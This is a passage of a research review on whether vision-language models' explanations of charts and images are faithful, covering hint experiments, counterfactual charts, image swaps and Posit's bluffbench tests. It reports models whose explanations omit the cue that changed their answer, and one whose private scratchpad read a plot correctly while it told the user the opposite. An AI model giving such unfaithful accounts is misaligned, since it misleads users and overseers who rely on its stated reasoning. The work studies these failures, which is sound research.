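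Detecting a cue's influence is even harder without knowing what the cue was. In *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models*, Sánchez Villegas, Lewis-Lim and colleagues (2026) added a misleading text hint to mathematical problems that appeared entirely in the image. Because models might choose the hinted answer by chance, they sampled ten answers with the hint and ten without. They told one judge model that a hint might be present, and asked another only whether the answer relied mainly on text or on the image.

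For VLMs with reasoning training, the informed judge did better, because these models often mentioned the hint. The uninformed judge tended to mistake their long, fluent traces for reasoning from the image. The uninformed judge did better for instruct models, which mentioned the hint less often but wrote short explanations that visibly contradicted the image. Someone who reads an explanation of a plot is usually in the position of the uninformed judge.

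### Whether silence shows unfaithfulness

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue that an explanation can omit a hint and still be faithful. A model's computation runs along many paths at once, so the explanation may be incomplete but accurate in what it includes. To test this, they gave text-only models three kinds of hint: a Stanford professor's opinion, an answer in the prompt's metadata, and black squares that marked an option. When three small models switched their answers, at least 80 per cent of their reasoning traces did not mention the hint.

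Many of these traces affected the answer even though they did not name the cue. Replacing the whole trace with three dots changed more than 20 per cent of the answers in many settings, and up to 72 per cent in larger models.

Zaman and Srivastava then separated two routes by which a hint can influence an answer. Let *x* be the question and *c* the trace that the model writes for it, let *x*ₕ be the question with the hint and *c*ₕ the trace that the model writes for that version, and let *p* be the probability of the endorsed answer. Averaged over questions, the two effects are:

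Direct effect = p(xₕ, c) − p(x, c)

Indirect effect = p(x, cₕ) − p(x, c)

Suppose a hint endorses "green", and the model gives green a 10 per cent probability with the original question and trace. If adding the hint while keeping that trace raises the probability to 30 per cent, the direct effect is 20 points. If leaving out the hint but using the trace the model wrote with it gives 35 per cent, the indirect effect is 25 points. When the hint was the professor's opinion, the indirect effect was above zero for all three small models on every dataset, even though the traces did not mention the professor. The traces therefore helped to change the answer rather than only justifying it afterwards.

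A third experiment is less convincing. For each question, Zaman and Srivastava sampled 128 responses and estimated the chance that at least one of *k* explanations would mention the hint. When the hint was the professor's opinion, the chance for one small model was close to 90 per cent with 16 explanations. They take this as a sign that single explanations are often merely incomplete. But a model that mentioned the hint at random in 13 per cent of its explanations would reach 89 per cent after 16 attempts, since 1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.89. For the other two kinds of hint, the chance barely rose with more explanations in the small models, which Zaman and Srivastava count as evidence against such randomness. However, the chance would also barely rise if a model almost never mentioned those hints.

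Their judge was weak too. It caught only 31 per cent of the true mentions, and only 36 per cent of the mentions it reported were real. The results from replacing traces also held for traces that contained none of the hint's words.

The indirect effect shows that a trace influenced the answer, but not that it named what the answer depended on. For example, a hint could lead a model to exaggerate in its trace how close the green points are, and then to answer "green" because of that exaggeration. The trace would have a large indirect effect but still mislead readers about why the model chose green. Barez and colleagues, whose standard does not allow a trace to leave out such a hint, reply that even if tests with hints overstate the problem, any notable rate of unmentioned influence is a serious risk. They also accept that frequent mentions of a hint would not prove the rest of a trace faithful.

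The two sides disagree mainly about whether omitting a cue is enough to make an explanation unfaithful. The steps an explanation does state may still have affected the answer. But if the aim is to learn which rule a model follows when it classifies points, an explanation that omits the cue that changed the answer describes the wrong rule, even if its other steps contributed.

### Editing or replacing the trace

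Researchers can also edit the model's reasoning, rather than the question, and check whether the answer changes. This works only when the reasoning comes before the answer. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested this by cutting the reasoning short, inserting mistakes, rewording it or replacing it with dots. In a text-only model with 175 billion parameters, the written reasoning changed fewer than 10 per cent of answers on three sets of science questions but more than 60 per cent on algebra problems. How much a single model relies on its written reasoning can therefore vary widely between tasks.

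Experiments with VLMs also find large differences in how much answers depend on the trace. When Sánchez Villegas and colleagues cut traces short on mathematical diagrams, models with reasoning training became steadily more accurate as more of the trace remained, while the accuracy of instruct models barely changed. Liu and colleagues found that replacing the image crops in a trace with the wrong parts of the image hardly changed accuracy, whereas introducing mistakes into the text changed it substantially. They attribute this to training that rewarded the models for including crops, whether or not they were useful.

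A correct answer that follows misleading reasoning can be a sign that the explanation is unfaithful. In *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026) made five open VLMs continue from a false opening statement. Accuracy fell sharply, but many of the answers that stayed correct contradicted the reasoning before them. The models with the most robust accuracy also contradicted themselves most often. Commercial models were less affected by misleading text and acknowledged it more often.

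When an answer does change with the trace, the cause may be the answer stated in the trace rather than the reasoning. Rahimiakbar and colleagues tested this by placing different texts before Qwen2.5-VL-7B's final answer, using 50 recoloured photographs with misleading cues in both image and text.

| Text before the final answer | Correct answers out of 50 |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| The explanation written with the cues present | 3 |
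| The explanation written without cues | 30 |
| Only the answer the model had given without cues | 38 |
| The explanation written without cues, with the answer removed | 1 |

Replacing the misled explanation with a clean one raised the score from 3 to 30. Supplying only the earlier answer worked better, and the clean explanation without its answer barely helped, so the gain is not good evidence that visual reasoning corrected the answer. The text left after removing the answer was mostly general strategy, though, so more specific visual reasoning might still help. Barez and colleagues add that an edited trace may be unlike anything the model would write itself, and that the model may change its answer for that reason.

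Ding, Ramadwar and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* by editing the image instead. They change something the explanation cited, for example by removing a racket's strings, and check whether the new answer and explanation fit the edited image.

### A planted cue for a scatter plot

None of these experiments used charts. Naming a polygon's colour requires finding one object, whereas classifying a query point may require comparing many distances. A cue could influence answers about plots more, because the visual evidence is harder to extract, or less, because nearby points of one class make the answer obvious.

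An equivalent test could place a false neighbour tally beside a correct scatter plot. Suppose seven of the nine points nearest the star are blue and two are green, and the model answers "blue" when it sees the plot alone. The researcher then adds a small box to the image stating that six of the nine nearest points are green and three are blue. Other versions would put the statement in the prompt instead, put it in both places, or give the true tally. Another would add a box of the same size with irrelevant text, to show whether clutter alone changes the answer.

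Unlike a bare endorsement, a tally is presented as a description of the evidence, so a model could reasonably rely on it. The prompt should therefore tell the model to classify the star from the plotted points only. The researcher would record whether the answer changes to green, whether the explanation mentions the tally, and how it describes the neighbours. If the explanation reports six green points without mentioning the tally, the model probably copied that number, because a correct count would give two and confusing the colours would give seven.

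If the answer changes to green and the only reason given is that the star is "closest to the green points", the explanation omits the influence of the tally. If the answer stays blue, the tally did not change it, but the model might still have looked at only one neighbour.

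## Changing or removing the chart and watching the answer

A planted cue adds something to the input that should not affect the answer. Another test changes either the chart's data, which should affect the answer, or only its styling, which should not. *Learning More from Less* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of asking "Which bar is higher?" about two bars, A and B, and then shortening A until B is the right answer. A model that answers "A" both times either ignored the bars or missed the change.

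Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025) report in *Chart-HQA* that LLaVA-1.5, an early VLM from 2023, correctly answered a question about a chart of countries' land areas. It gave the same answer after the researchers swapped the areas of China and the USA, and again when they left the chart out. The model had probably learned the answer in training.

### Numbers with a blank, misleading or correct plot

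Li, Sun and Wattenberg (2025), in *Does visualization help AI understand data?*, tested whether a scatter plot helps a model that already has the same data as numbers. They used GPT-4.1 (April 2025) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024), both now far behind the best models. For each dataset, the models received one of five inputs: the numbers alone, the numbers with a blank image, the numbers with a misleading plot, the numbers with the correct plot, or the correct plot alone. The researchers prompted the models to identify patterns, trends and features of interest.

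| Task | Data | Misleading plot | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters | 120 points in two to five groups | A single group | Giving the right number of groups |
| Curve | 20 points along a parabola, with three to nine past its turning point | A straight-line trend | Using a word such as "parabola" or "quadratic" |
| Outlier | 50 points near a line, one of them shifted up or down | The points before the shift | Naming the shifted point as an outlier |

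Each task had four levels of difficulty and 100 datasets per level, for a total of 12,000 trials across both models and all five inputs. The researchers used a keyword search to score the curve task and Gemini 2.5 Flash to score the other two. They checked about a tenth of the scores by hand.

The correct plot helped most on the harder datasets. With four or five clusters, GPT-4.1 was at least 2.3 times as accurate with the correct plot as without it, and Claude was at least 1.7 times as accurate. A blank image brought no such gain, so the improvement did not come from merely having an image in the input. The plot also contained no data that the numbers lacked, so the models must have extracted something from the plotted points that they had failed to extract from the numbers.

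Misleading plots produced the worst results on all three tasks. On the curve task, the models had fewer than half as many successes with a plot of a straight line as with any other input. They also used words such as "curved" and "nonlinear" up to eight times less often, although the numbers in the prompt still described a parabola. The two models rarely mentioned that the plot and the numbers conflicted, doing so in only seven of 800 trials on the cluster task.

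An answer can depend heavily on a plot and still be wrong. When only three points lay past the parabola's turning point, Claude described the trend as logarithmic, logistic or sigmoid in 25 per cent of replies when it had only the numbers and in 91 per cent when it had the correct plot. A parabola that has barely turned looks much like a curve that levels off, so Claude seems to have used the overall shape without checking the last few points.

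These plots had unlabelled axes and showed invented data, so the models could not rely on knowledge of the subject, as they can with published charts.

### Rebuilding benchmark charts with different data

In *CHARTOGRAPHER*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2026) altered the data in published charts and asked the same questions again. They used 440 questions about 321 charts from three benchmarks: ChartQA, which draws on charts from the web; CharXiv, which draws on scientific papers; and ChartMuseum, a varied collection that includes maps, timelines and infographics.

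OpenAI's GPT-5.2 first converted each chart into a dataset and a separate Python program that draws the chart from it. It compared the redrawn chart with the original and revised its work up to five times, and human reviewers decided the difficult cases. GPT-5.2 then wrote one program to generate new data of the same kind, with different values, rankings or trends, and another to compute the right answer from that data. Running the generator ten times produced ten altered charts with the same design and, apart from occasional small edits, the same question.

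The redrawn chart with unaltered data is a control, because it differs from the original only in appearance. The researchers inspected all 98 redrawn ChartMuseum charts and found only minor differences from the originals. They judged that 138 of the 142 questions about them were as hard as before, two were easier and two were harder.

Fifteen models answered the questions, each writing a brief explanation before its answer. The table gives average accuracy in per cent for the nine commercial and six open models. The last column includes an altered chart only if the model had answered correctly on the original.

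| Benchmark | Models | Original | Redrawn, same data | Altered data | Altered data, original correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChartQA | Commercial | 91.6 | 92.2 | 88.6 | 92.9 |
| ChartQA | Open | 83.1 | 82.7 | 78.4 | 85.1 |
| CharXiv | Commercial | 59.2 | 65.0 | 61.6 | 72.6 |
| CharXiv | Open | 35.2 | 37.5 | 34.6 | 47.3 |
| ChartMuseum | Commercial | 56.7 | 57.1 | 44.7 | 57.9 |
| ChartMuseum | Open | 27.5 | 26.7 | 23.5 | 41.0 |

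A model can score about the same on original and altered charts yet answer inconsistently across versions of the same chart. GPT-5.4 scored 77.0 per cent on the original CharXiv charts and 80.3 per cent on the altered ones, but it was right on only 84.8 per cent of the altered versions of charts it had originally solved. The published figures imply that it was also right on about 65 per cent of the altered versions of charts it had originally failed, and these gains more than offset the losses.

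Only part of this inconsistency comes from changing the data. The 15 models gave 959 correct answers on the original ChartMuseum charts, and 744 of these (78 per cent) were still correct when the charts were redrawn with the same data. When the data were altered, about 55 per cent were still correct, a figure calculated from the published accuracies. About half of this 45-point drop can therefore be explained by the new styling or by the fact that a model may answer differently each time. The other half is a better measure of the difficulty models have with new data.

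When commercial models had solved an original ChartMuseum chart, they wrongly repeated their old answer on 9.4 per cent of the altered versions and gave a new wrong answer on 32.7 per cent. For open models the figures were 15.8 and 43.2 per cent. Most failures were therefore new answers, which suggests that the models responded to the altered chart but misread it. But the rate of wrongly repeated answers probably understates how often models ignore the changes, because some alterations leave the right answer unchanged, and a model that repeats its answer without using the data is then marked correct.

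One ChartMuseum question is about when an index of metals prices peaked. The answer is May 2024 in the original chart and December 2024 in an altered version, where the time axis has a label for November but none for December. GPT-5.4 correctly answered December. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote that the line peaked around November or December, then answered November. Gemini 2.5 Pro also answered November, after tracing the peak to the "Nov" label. Both wrong answers depended on the line, since they moved from May to November when the peak moved from May to December. But both models seem to have used the nearest printed label instead of working out the missing one. This shortcut would not show up on the original chart, because the correct month is printed on its axis.

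A CharXiv question about a scatter plot asks how many points have a value below 0.1. In one altered version, the correct count rose from three to six, and GPT-5.4 answered six while GPT-5.4 mini answered five. Across the commercial models and all ten versions, 45 per cent of the answers were correct, 45 per cent were new wrong answers and 10 per cent repeated the original answer. Several points lay close to the threshold, so a small error in reading their positions could change the count.

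Accuracy also depends on the type of question. Commercial models answered questions about altered versions of ChartMuseum charts they had already solved. They were right 78.7 per cent of the time when the answer depended on printed text and 46.0 per cent when it depended on the drawn marks. Classifying a query point in a scatter plot depends almost entirely on drawn marks.

The explanations also changed less than the charts did. One chart shows the ages at which a person pursued various activities, and the question asks which "time waster" lasted longest. For the original chart, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered "Watching TV" and wrote that it ran from early childhood to age 32. It gave the same answer and nearly the same explanation for an altered chart in which another activity lasted longest. A judge model rated, from 0 to 100, how far each explanation repeated specific claims from the original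 one. GPT-5.4's explanations averaged 89.1 when it wrongly repeated its original answer and 59.2 when it gave a new wrong answer.

This comparison is weaker evidence of memorisation than it looks, because two explanations of the same answer will resemble each other anyway. Jiang and colleagues accept that their results cannot distinguish memory of the original chart from a fresh misreading. *Charts-of-Thought* (2025) offers some evidence against memorisation, reporting that models did well on modified charts with randomised data when the prompt guided them to extract the values before analysing them.

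Training can also make models better at reading charts that differ in small details. Bao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 4,000 pairs of similar charts with different answers, rewarding it for matching each answer to the correct chart. Its average score on CharXiv rose from 61.4 to 68.9 per cent.

### Swapping the image in the middle of an answer

Reasoning models often write statements such as "let me check the figure again" in their explanations. *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the model then uses the image, in an experiment called VisualSwap. The experiment uses 800 pairs of similar images, 200 from each of four benchmarks. Within each pair, the same question has a different answer for each image. Five volunteers viewed 50 pairs each and found the relevant difference every time.

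The model first reasons about one image. The researchers then replace it with the other, keep the reasoning, add a sentence such as "Wait, let me check the figure again" and let the model continue. The software processes the whole input again, so the model has full access to the new image. In a second version, the user asks the model to check in a new message. The table shows accuracy in per cent for two sizes of Qwen3-VL.

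| Model | No swap | Swap, check within the model's answer | Swap, check requested by the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B instruct | 69.1 | 46.6 | 58.2 |
| 8B thinking | 76.0 | 36.6 | 67.5 |
| 235B instruct | 81.1 | 61.3 | 77.9 |
| 235B thinking | 88.8 | 34.1 | 85.4 |

All 15 open models in the study became less accurate after the swap, and the thinking version of ERNIE-4.5-VL fell furthest, from 79.9 to 19.6 per cent. Average accuracy on the two sets of images, tested separately, never differed by more than 6.3 points, so the drop was not due to the new images being harder. The thinking models in the table were more accurate than the instruct models before the swap but less accurate after it.

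In one example, a bar chart shows a bar called Burlywood with a length of about 8 and another called Salmon with a length of about 5. Asked whether Burlywood is the minimum, the model correctly answers no. In the second image, Burlywood is the shortest bar. The model writes that it will check the figure, but then repeats the old lengths and answers no again. On another bar chart, the model correctly identifies that a bar has become shorter and corrects its answer.

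The model did not write the added sentence itself, so Shi and colleagues also swapped images at points where it had written something like "wait" on its own. Accuracy for the 235B thinking model was then 35.3 per cent, about the same as before. Even a completely unrelated image often went unmentioned. This model detected the change in 35.6 per cent of cases when the check was part of its own answer and 98.3 per cent when the user requested it.

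Accuracy fell sharply as more of the earlier reasoning was retained. On questions from MathVista, the 235B thinking model scored 93.5 per cent with none of its reasoning retained, 75.0 per cent with the first quarter, 53.5 per cent with half and 29.5 per cent with all of it. Doubling the weight that the 8B thinking model placed on the image during the check raised its accuracy from 36.6 to 54.8 per cent, so too little use of the image is part of the cause. Shi and colleagues could not run the main test on commercial models, whose interfaces do not let outsiders insert text into the middle of an answer.

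These results undermine the statement "let me check the figure again", but not necessarily the reasoning before it. In normal use the image doesn't change, and a model that has written down the lengths of the bars can work from its notes. Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen2.5-VL-32B on counting coloured objects in *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* When they cut off the model's access to the image partway through its answer, accuracy fell much more if it had not yet written down the colours it needed than if it had. Substituting image data from another scene shifted the count towards the count for that scene, mainly before the model had written down the colours.

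A VLM that explains a scatter plot may thus use the plot when listing the neighbours and then ignore it. Swapping the plot before the model lists the neighbours would test whether the list comes from the plot, and swapping it afterwards would test whether the model uses the plot again when it later writes "checking again".

### Questions about images the model never received

Removing the image shows how much of a model's accuracy doesn't depend on it. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models 200 questions about images, such as what type of fracture an X-ray shows, without supplying any. The models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described visual details in over 60 per cent of cases on average. With extra instructions of the kind common in benchmarks, most models did so 90 to 100 per cent of the time. The researchers call these descriptions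 mirages and found no noticeable difference between them and descriptions of real images.

They also ran four commercial models on six benchmarks with the images or videos removed. The models averaged 70 to 80 per cent of the accuracy they had with them. Some of this is luck, because guessing among four options gives 25 per cent. But GPT-5.1 answered 829 of the 1,730 questions in MMMU-Pro (48 per cent) correctly without images, compared with 76 per cent with them. It did worse on most types of question when they told it that the image was missing and asked it to guess.

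Asadi and colleagues then removed every question that any of three models had answered correctly without the image, which left about a quarter of each of the three benchmarks they filtered. On the remaining questions about microscope images, GPT-5.1 scored 15.4 per cent with the images, down from 61.5 per cent on the full set. That is below the 20 per cent expected from guessing among five options, so the filter probably left many questions whose wording suggests a wrong answer, making the model seem worse at reading images than it is.

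A model that can answer without an image may still use the image when it receives one, and Asadi and colleagues do not claim otherwise. *Mirage Probes* (2026) compares each model's answers with and without the image, but treats the result only as a proxy, because one cannot tell from the output alone whether the model used the image.

Training may do little to discourage mirages. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, calculate how much a model loses in training if it ignores images. Let Q be the question, V the image and A the right answer, and let H measure the average uncertainty about the answer. The best model that ignores the image has a training loss that exceeds the best possible loss by

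H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V) = I(A; V | Q),

which is the information that the image adds about the answer once the question is known. Suppose a plot always settles which of two classes is right. If the question already makes one class 99 per cent likely, ignoring the plot costs only about 0.08 bits per question. If the classes are equally likely, it costs a full bit. Standard training data also contain no missing or mismatched images, so the loss never penalises a model for answering without valid evidence.

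To see how often this happens, Ahmed and colleagues paired each of 1,000 questions with its own image, a black image, a wrong image of the same kind and a wrong image of a different kind. Ten open models answered as though they had valid evidence in 45 to 88 per cent of the cases with a black or wrong image. Training them to decline in such cases lowered the range to 3 to 18 per cent. Most of the remaining failures involved wrong images of the same kind, such as one chest X-ray in place of another. But after training, one model wrongly declined to answer in 3.5 to 25 per cent of cases with valid images, depending on the training run.

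Questions about a scatter plot of embeddings are harder to answer without seeing the plot than most benchmark questions. If the classes are equally common and the prompt reveals nothing else about the query point, a model without the plot can only guess. Accuracy well above chance then shows that the answers depend on the plot. But if "green" is the correct answer for 90 per cent of the items, a model can score 90 per cent by always answering "green".

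### Edits that separate one rule from another

A model can depend on the plot and still use a very crude rule. A model that uses only the nearest point will change its answer whenever that point changes colour, but so will many models that use all the points. Telling them apart requires edits for which the two rules give different answers.

The five-point plot from earlier illustrates this. Its query point is at (0, 0), the green points are A (1, 0), D (3, 4) and E (0, −6), and the blue points are B (0, 2) and C (−3, 0). The table shows the answer each of five rules produces for the original plot and for four copies, each with a single change.

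| Rule | Original | A turned blue | C turned green | E turned blue | E moved to (0, −12) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest point | green | blue | green | green | green |
| Majority of nearest three | blue | blue | green | blue | blue |
| Majority of all five | green | blue | green | blue | green |
| Class with the nearer centre | green | blue | green | blue | blue |
| Class with the smaller average distance | blue | blue | blue | green | blue |

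Three of the five rules predict that turning A blue will switch the answer from green to blue, so this edit alone can't distinguish them. The other edits can. Turning E blue changes the answer if the model uses all five points or the class centres, but not if it uses only the nearest point. Moving E further away changes the answer only if the model compares class centres. Each rule gives a different sequence of answers across the five plots.

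The other half of the test is to change the plot's styling. Enlarging the fonts or changing the marker shape for every point should not change any answer. Swapping green and blue throughout the plot should reverse every answer, so the swap would expose a model that simply favours green. Because models sometimes change their answers between runs, a researcher would need many such plots and several answers to each. Real models may also mix rules, or use different ones for crowded and sparse plots.

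Unlike Chartographer's questions, this test doesn't need a correct answer. The plot doesn't show the item's true class, so the rules can give different answers without any of them being wrong. The researcher compares the model's answers with the predictions of each rule, and then with the model's explanations. If the model explains its answers by a majority of nearby points but the answers match the first row of the table, the explanations describe the wrong rule. The answers to the edited plots can also help show which rule an ambiguous phrase such as "closest to the green points" refers to.

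## bluffbench: describing plots that contradict expectations

A VLM can often describe a plot correctly without using it. Powerful cars tend to burn more fuel, so a model that has learned this can write that fuel efficiency falls as horsepower rises and usually be right. Simon Couch and Sara Altman of Posit, which makes the data-analysis program RStudio, built a test called bluffbench to find out where such descriptions come from. They alter the data, as in a counterfactual chart, but choose changes that contradict what a model has probably learned about the subject.

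The idea came from a routine check. Couch and Altman (2026), in *Agents for correct transparent and reproducible data analysis*, recall building an agent, a model that can run code and act on the results, and wanting to know whether it received the plots it drew. They used mtcars, a dataset about cars that comes with the programming language R and appears in thousands of online examples. Before the agent drew anything, they secretly replaced each car's horsepower *h* with

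h′ = h_max − h,

where h_max is the highest horsepower in the dataset. The most powerful car now has a value of zero, and the correlation between horsepower and miles per gallon keeps its strength but changes from negative to positive. The agent drew the rising cloud of points and reported a strong negative association.

Couch and Altman first suspected that the image was not reaching the model, and tried sending it in different formats. Then they had the agent run code that draws between three and ten points in a random colour. The code drew three cyan points, and the agent correctly reported their number and colour. It could hardly have done so without the image, so the plots were reaching the model.

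The unaltered dataset would never have exposed the problem, because both possible sources of the description lead to the same answer.

| Source of the description | Ordinary plot (falling) | Altered plot (rising) |
|---|---|---|
| The plot | "Falls", correct | "Rises", correct |
| Knowledge of cars | "Falls", correct | "Falls", wrong |

A model could still answer wrongly on the altered plot because it reads plots poorly in general. To rule that out, one also needs to know how well it reads plots about which it has no expectations.

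### The conditions and the grading

In *When plotting, LLMs see what they expect to see*, Couch and Altman (2025) describe the first version of the test, which has three conditions. The "mocked" condition uses altered versions of 11 well-known datasets, including mtcars, diamond prices and iris flower measurements. The "intuitive" condition uses 13 invented datasets whose names suggest a relationship that the data do not contain. The "baseline" condition uses generic names such as x and y, so the model has little reason to expect any particular pattern.

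The model has one tool, which draws a plot from code the model writes. The model receives the image and describes what the plot shows. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is the judge. According to the *bluffbench* documentation, it compares each description with written guidance on what an accurate one would report. This is easier than judging whether a model's confidence fits its reasoning, because the guidance states the pattern in the plot.

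Three leading models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, described each altered or invented dataset three times, which gives 33 mocked and 39 intuitive responses per model. Three descriptions of the same plot are not independent, so the results depend heavily on the choice of the 11 mocked and 13 intuitive datasets. Posit gives these score ranges for November 2025.

| Condition | Data | Range of scores |
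|---|---|---|
| Mocked | Well-known datasets, secretly altered | Below 10% |
| Intuitive | Invented data with misleading names | 50–65% |
| Baseline | Data with generic names | 67–85% |

All three models described the altered car plot as showing a negative relationship. They did better on one of the invented datasets, which records the weekly study time and exam scores of 75 students. The two are almost unrelated, except that students who studied for about 20 to 25 hours scored far above the rest. All three models mentioned this group, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 also said that more study went with slightly better scores on average, which one would expect but the data do not show. A single description can therefore include one statement that must come from the plot and another that probably does not.

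The wording of a description gave little indication of whether it matched the plot. In another altered dataset, the height of trees rises and then falls as their circumference increases. Couch and Altman show three descriptions of this plot by one model, similar in length, tone and vocabulary, but only one reports the curve. A reader without the plot could not have identified that one, even by counting words such as "clear" or "strong".

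### Reading the plot and reporting something else

In *LLMs interpret plots well, until expectations interfere*, Altman and Couch (2026) tested whether GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were simply bad at reading plots. The first column of scores is for baseline plots that the models drew themselves, and the second is for the image alone.

| Model | Baseline, own plot | Baseline, image only |
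|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 97% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 92% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85% | 87% |

These models still mostly failed in the mocked condition. In one altered dataset, larger diamonds cost less than smaller ones, and no model reported this. A falling trend is no harder to read when the axes are labelled for diamonds than when they are labelled x and y, so Altman and Couch concluded that the models' vision was not the problem. The comparison is weaker for the invented datasets because their patterns can be more complicated than those in the baseline. Plotting the same points twice, once with suggestive names and once with generic ones, would remove that difference.

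Altman and Couch then tried three ways to make the models report what the plots showed. The first prompt asked the model to write a memo to itself describing only the visual elements, as if it knew nothing about the subject, before giving its interpretation. The second added up to 2,000 tokens of extended thinking. In the third, a separate copy of the model described the plot without access to the conversation and passed its description on. With Claude Opus 4.5, none of these raised the mocked score above about 10 per cent. On the invented datasets, the memo raised accuracy to 92 per cent.

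The separate copy, instructed to ignore axis labels and outside context, usually described the altered plots well, even though the labels were still in the image. The main model then questioned or disregarded the description. In one case, the copy correctly reported that diamond prices fell with size, but the main model reported to the user that they rose. When the main model had a private scratchpad for its reasoning, it wrote there that the association in the car plot was positive, then reported a negative one.

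The scratchpad was grounded, in the sense used earlier, but the answer was not. The scratchpad came first but did not determine the answer. Someone who read only the scratchpad would have seen a correct analysis of the plot and been misled about what the model told the user.

Altman and Couch also placed the correct description at the start of the model's reply. The model usually continued by contradicting it. Measured accuracy rose, but mainly because the judge gave credit for the inserted text. In the experiment on recoloured photographs, by contrast, supplying Qwen2.5-VL-7B's earlier answer corrected most of its errors. That model had no comparable store of examples showing what colour the objects should be, which may be why a few words were enough to change its answer.

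Couch and Altman suggest that the models prioritise appearing to move an analysis forward over being correct. A simpler possible explanation is that descriptions of mtcars as showing a negative relationship are so common in training data that this continuation may remain the most probable one whatever the plot shows. The experiments do not distinguish between these explanations. Altman and Couch point to a similar result by Vo and colleagues (2025), who found that models counted a dog's legs correctly when it had four but not when it had five. Counting legs does not involve moving an analysis forward, so this result slightly favours the simpler explanation.

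### When expectations should win

A model can be right to trust its prior knowledge over its reading of a plot. Suppose that one familiar dataset in a hundred is shown with its trend reversed, and that the model reads the direction of a trend correctly 98 per cent of the time. The odds beforehand are 99 to 1 that the plot shows the expected trend. An apparent reversal is 49 times as likely when the trend really is reversed as when it isn't, so the odds after the model sees one are 99 to 49, or about 2 to 1, that the plot shows the expected trend and the model has misread it. With an accuracy of 99.9 per cent, the odds are about 10 to 1 that the trend is reversed.

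So a model that often misreads plots has some reason to rely on prior knowledge. GPT-5.2 had much less reason to, since it made no errors on the baseline plots it drew. Even at 2 to 1, a careful analyst would mention the conflict instead of confidently reporting the expected trend.

It also matters whether the model is describing the plot or making a claim about cars. The altered plot is excellent evidence that the plotted points rise, but poor evidence that powerful cars use less fuel. An analyst who saw it would report the rise and suspect the data. Altman and Couch want models to do the same, so they don't simply tell their agents to ignore labels and outside information, which real analyses depend on.

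The distinction also applies to a query point in a t-SNE plot. If the legend names the classes "frog" and "lorry", and the prompt describes the item as a small green amphibian, the model can answer "frog" without using the plot. A researcher could create a conflict by placing the query point among the lorry points. But "frog" would still be a sensible answer to the question of what the item is, so the researcher would have to ask which class the nearest points belong to.

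Altman and Couch acknowledge that their set-up is adversarial. Users rarely try to trick a model, such stark conflicts may be rare, and a model is more likely to describe the diamonds plot correctly if the user says that the data have changed. They consider the invented datasets more realistic and care more about those scores. But the adversarial cases are more useful for testing where a description comes from, because a model could describe an ordinary plot correctly while ignoring it.

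### The scores of 2026

The January interventions helped little on the altered datasets, but newer models did far better without them. Posit lists the models that set a new record in the mocked condition when they were released.

| Model | Release | Mocked score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 12% |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 33% |
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | March 2026 | 39% |
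| Gemini 3.5 Flash | May 2026 | 67% |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 73% |

Another of Posit's charts puts Claude Sonnet 4.5 in single digits, but a single response could explain the discrepancy. All six scores in the table match whole numbers of correct answers out of 33, from 3 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 24 for Claude Fable 5. The top two models are only two answers apart, so their order means little. The overall rise is far too large to be chance. If the 33 responses are treated as independent, the 95 per cent intervals are roughly 3 to 24 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 56 to 85 per cent for Claude Fable 5, although this assumption makes the intervals too narrow.

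Claude Fable 5's score may understate its ability. When Anthropic's safety filters associate a request with certain subjects, including biology, Anthropic passes it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. This happened on almost all the samples that Fable 5 failed. Opus 4.8 scored above 50 per cent, although Couch, reporting the first results in May, called it only a modest improvement on earlier Opus models and singled out Gemini 3.5 Flash. Posit expects any human data scientist to score close to 100 per cent, but does not report testing any.

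Newer models may score higher partly because they recognise the trick, since the test and posts about it were already public and may have entered their training data. The test conversations are also much simpler than real ones, so the higher scores may not carry over to practical use. The model normally has no system prompt (standing instructions from the developer) and describes the plot at once, whereas an agent in practice may interpret a plot hundreds of messages into a conversation.

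Posit addressed part of this while developing a successor. It tried the same kind of trick in longer, more realistic conversations, and in most cases the trick no longer fooled current models. It also reversed the trick by asking models to alter the data and then showing them a plot of the original relationship. The models reliably noted that the plotted data looked unaltered. A model that had only memorised that the mtcars plot in this test rises would not have noticed this.

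Instructions had also become more useful. Posit's own agent, Posit Assistant, which has extensive prompts about correctness, outscored the bare test set-up on the invented datasets with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8, but not with the smaller Haiku 4.5. In 2025, Couch and Altman had found that changing system prompts and tool descriptions made little difference.

### bluffbench2 and subtle artefacts

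Posit published a successor, bluffbench2, in July 2026. It has no misleading names. The model works as a coding agent and first handles a few routine requests, along with irrelevant automatic reminders like those real agents receive. The user then asks for a plot that contains a subtle artefact, a pattern that reveals a fault in the data. Examples include a sensor stuck at one value, swapped columns, and measurements in different units.

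The model gets a full point if it mentions the artefact unprompted. If it doesn't, the user asks what it sees in the plot, and mentioning the artefact then earns half a point. Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which also led the original test, had the best scores, at 16 per cent each. According to Altman and Couch (2026), in *AI Newsletter*, no OpenAI model exceeded 10 per cent.

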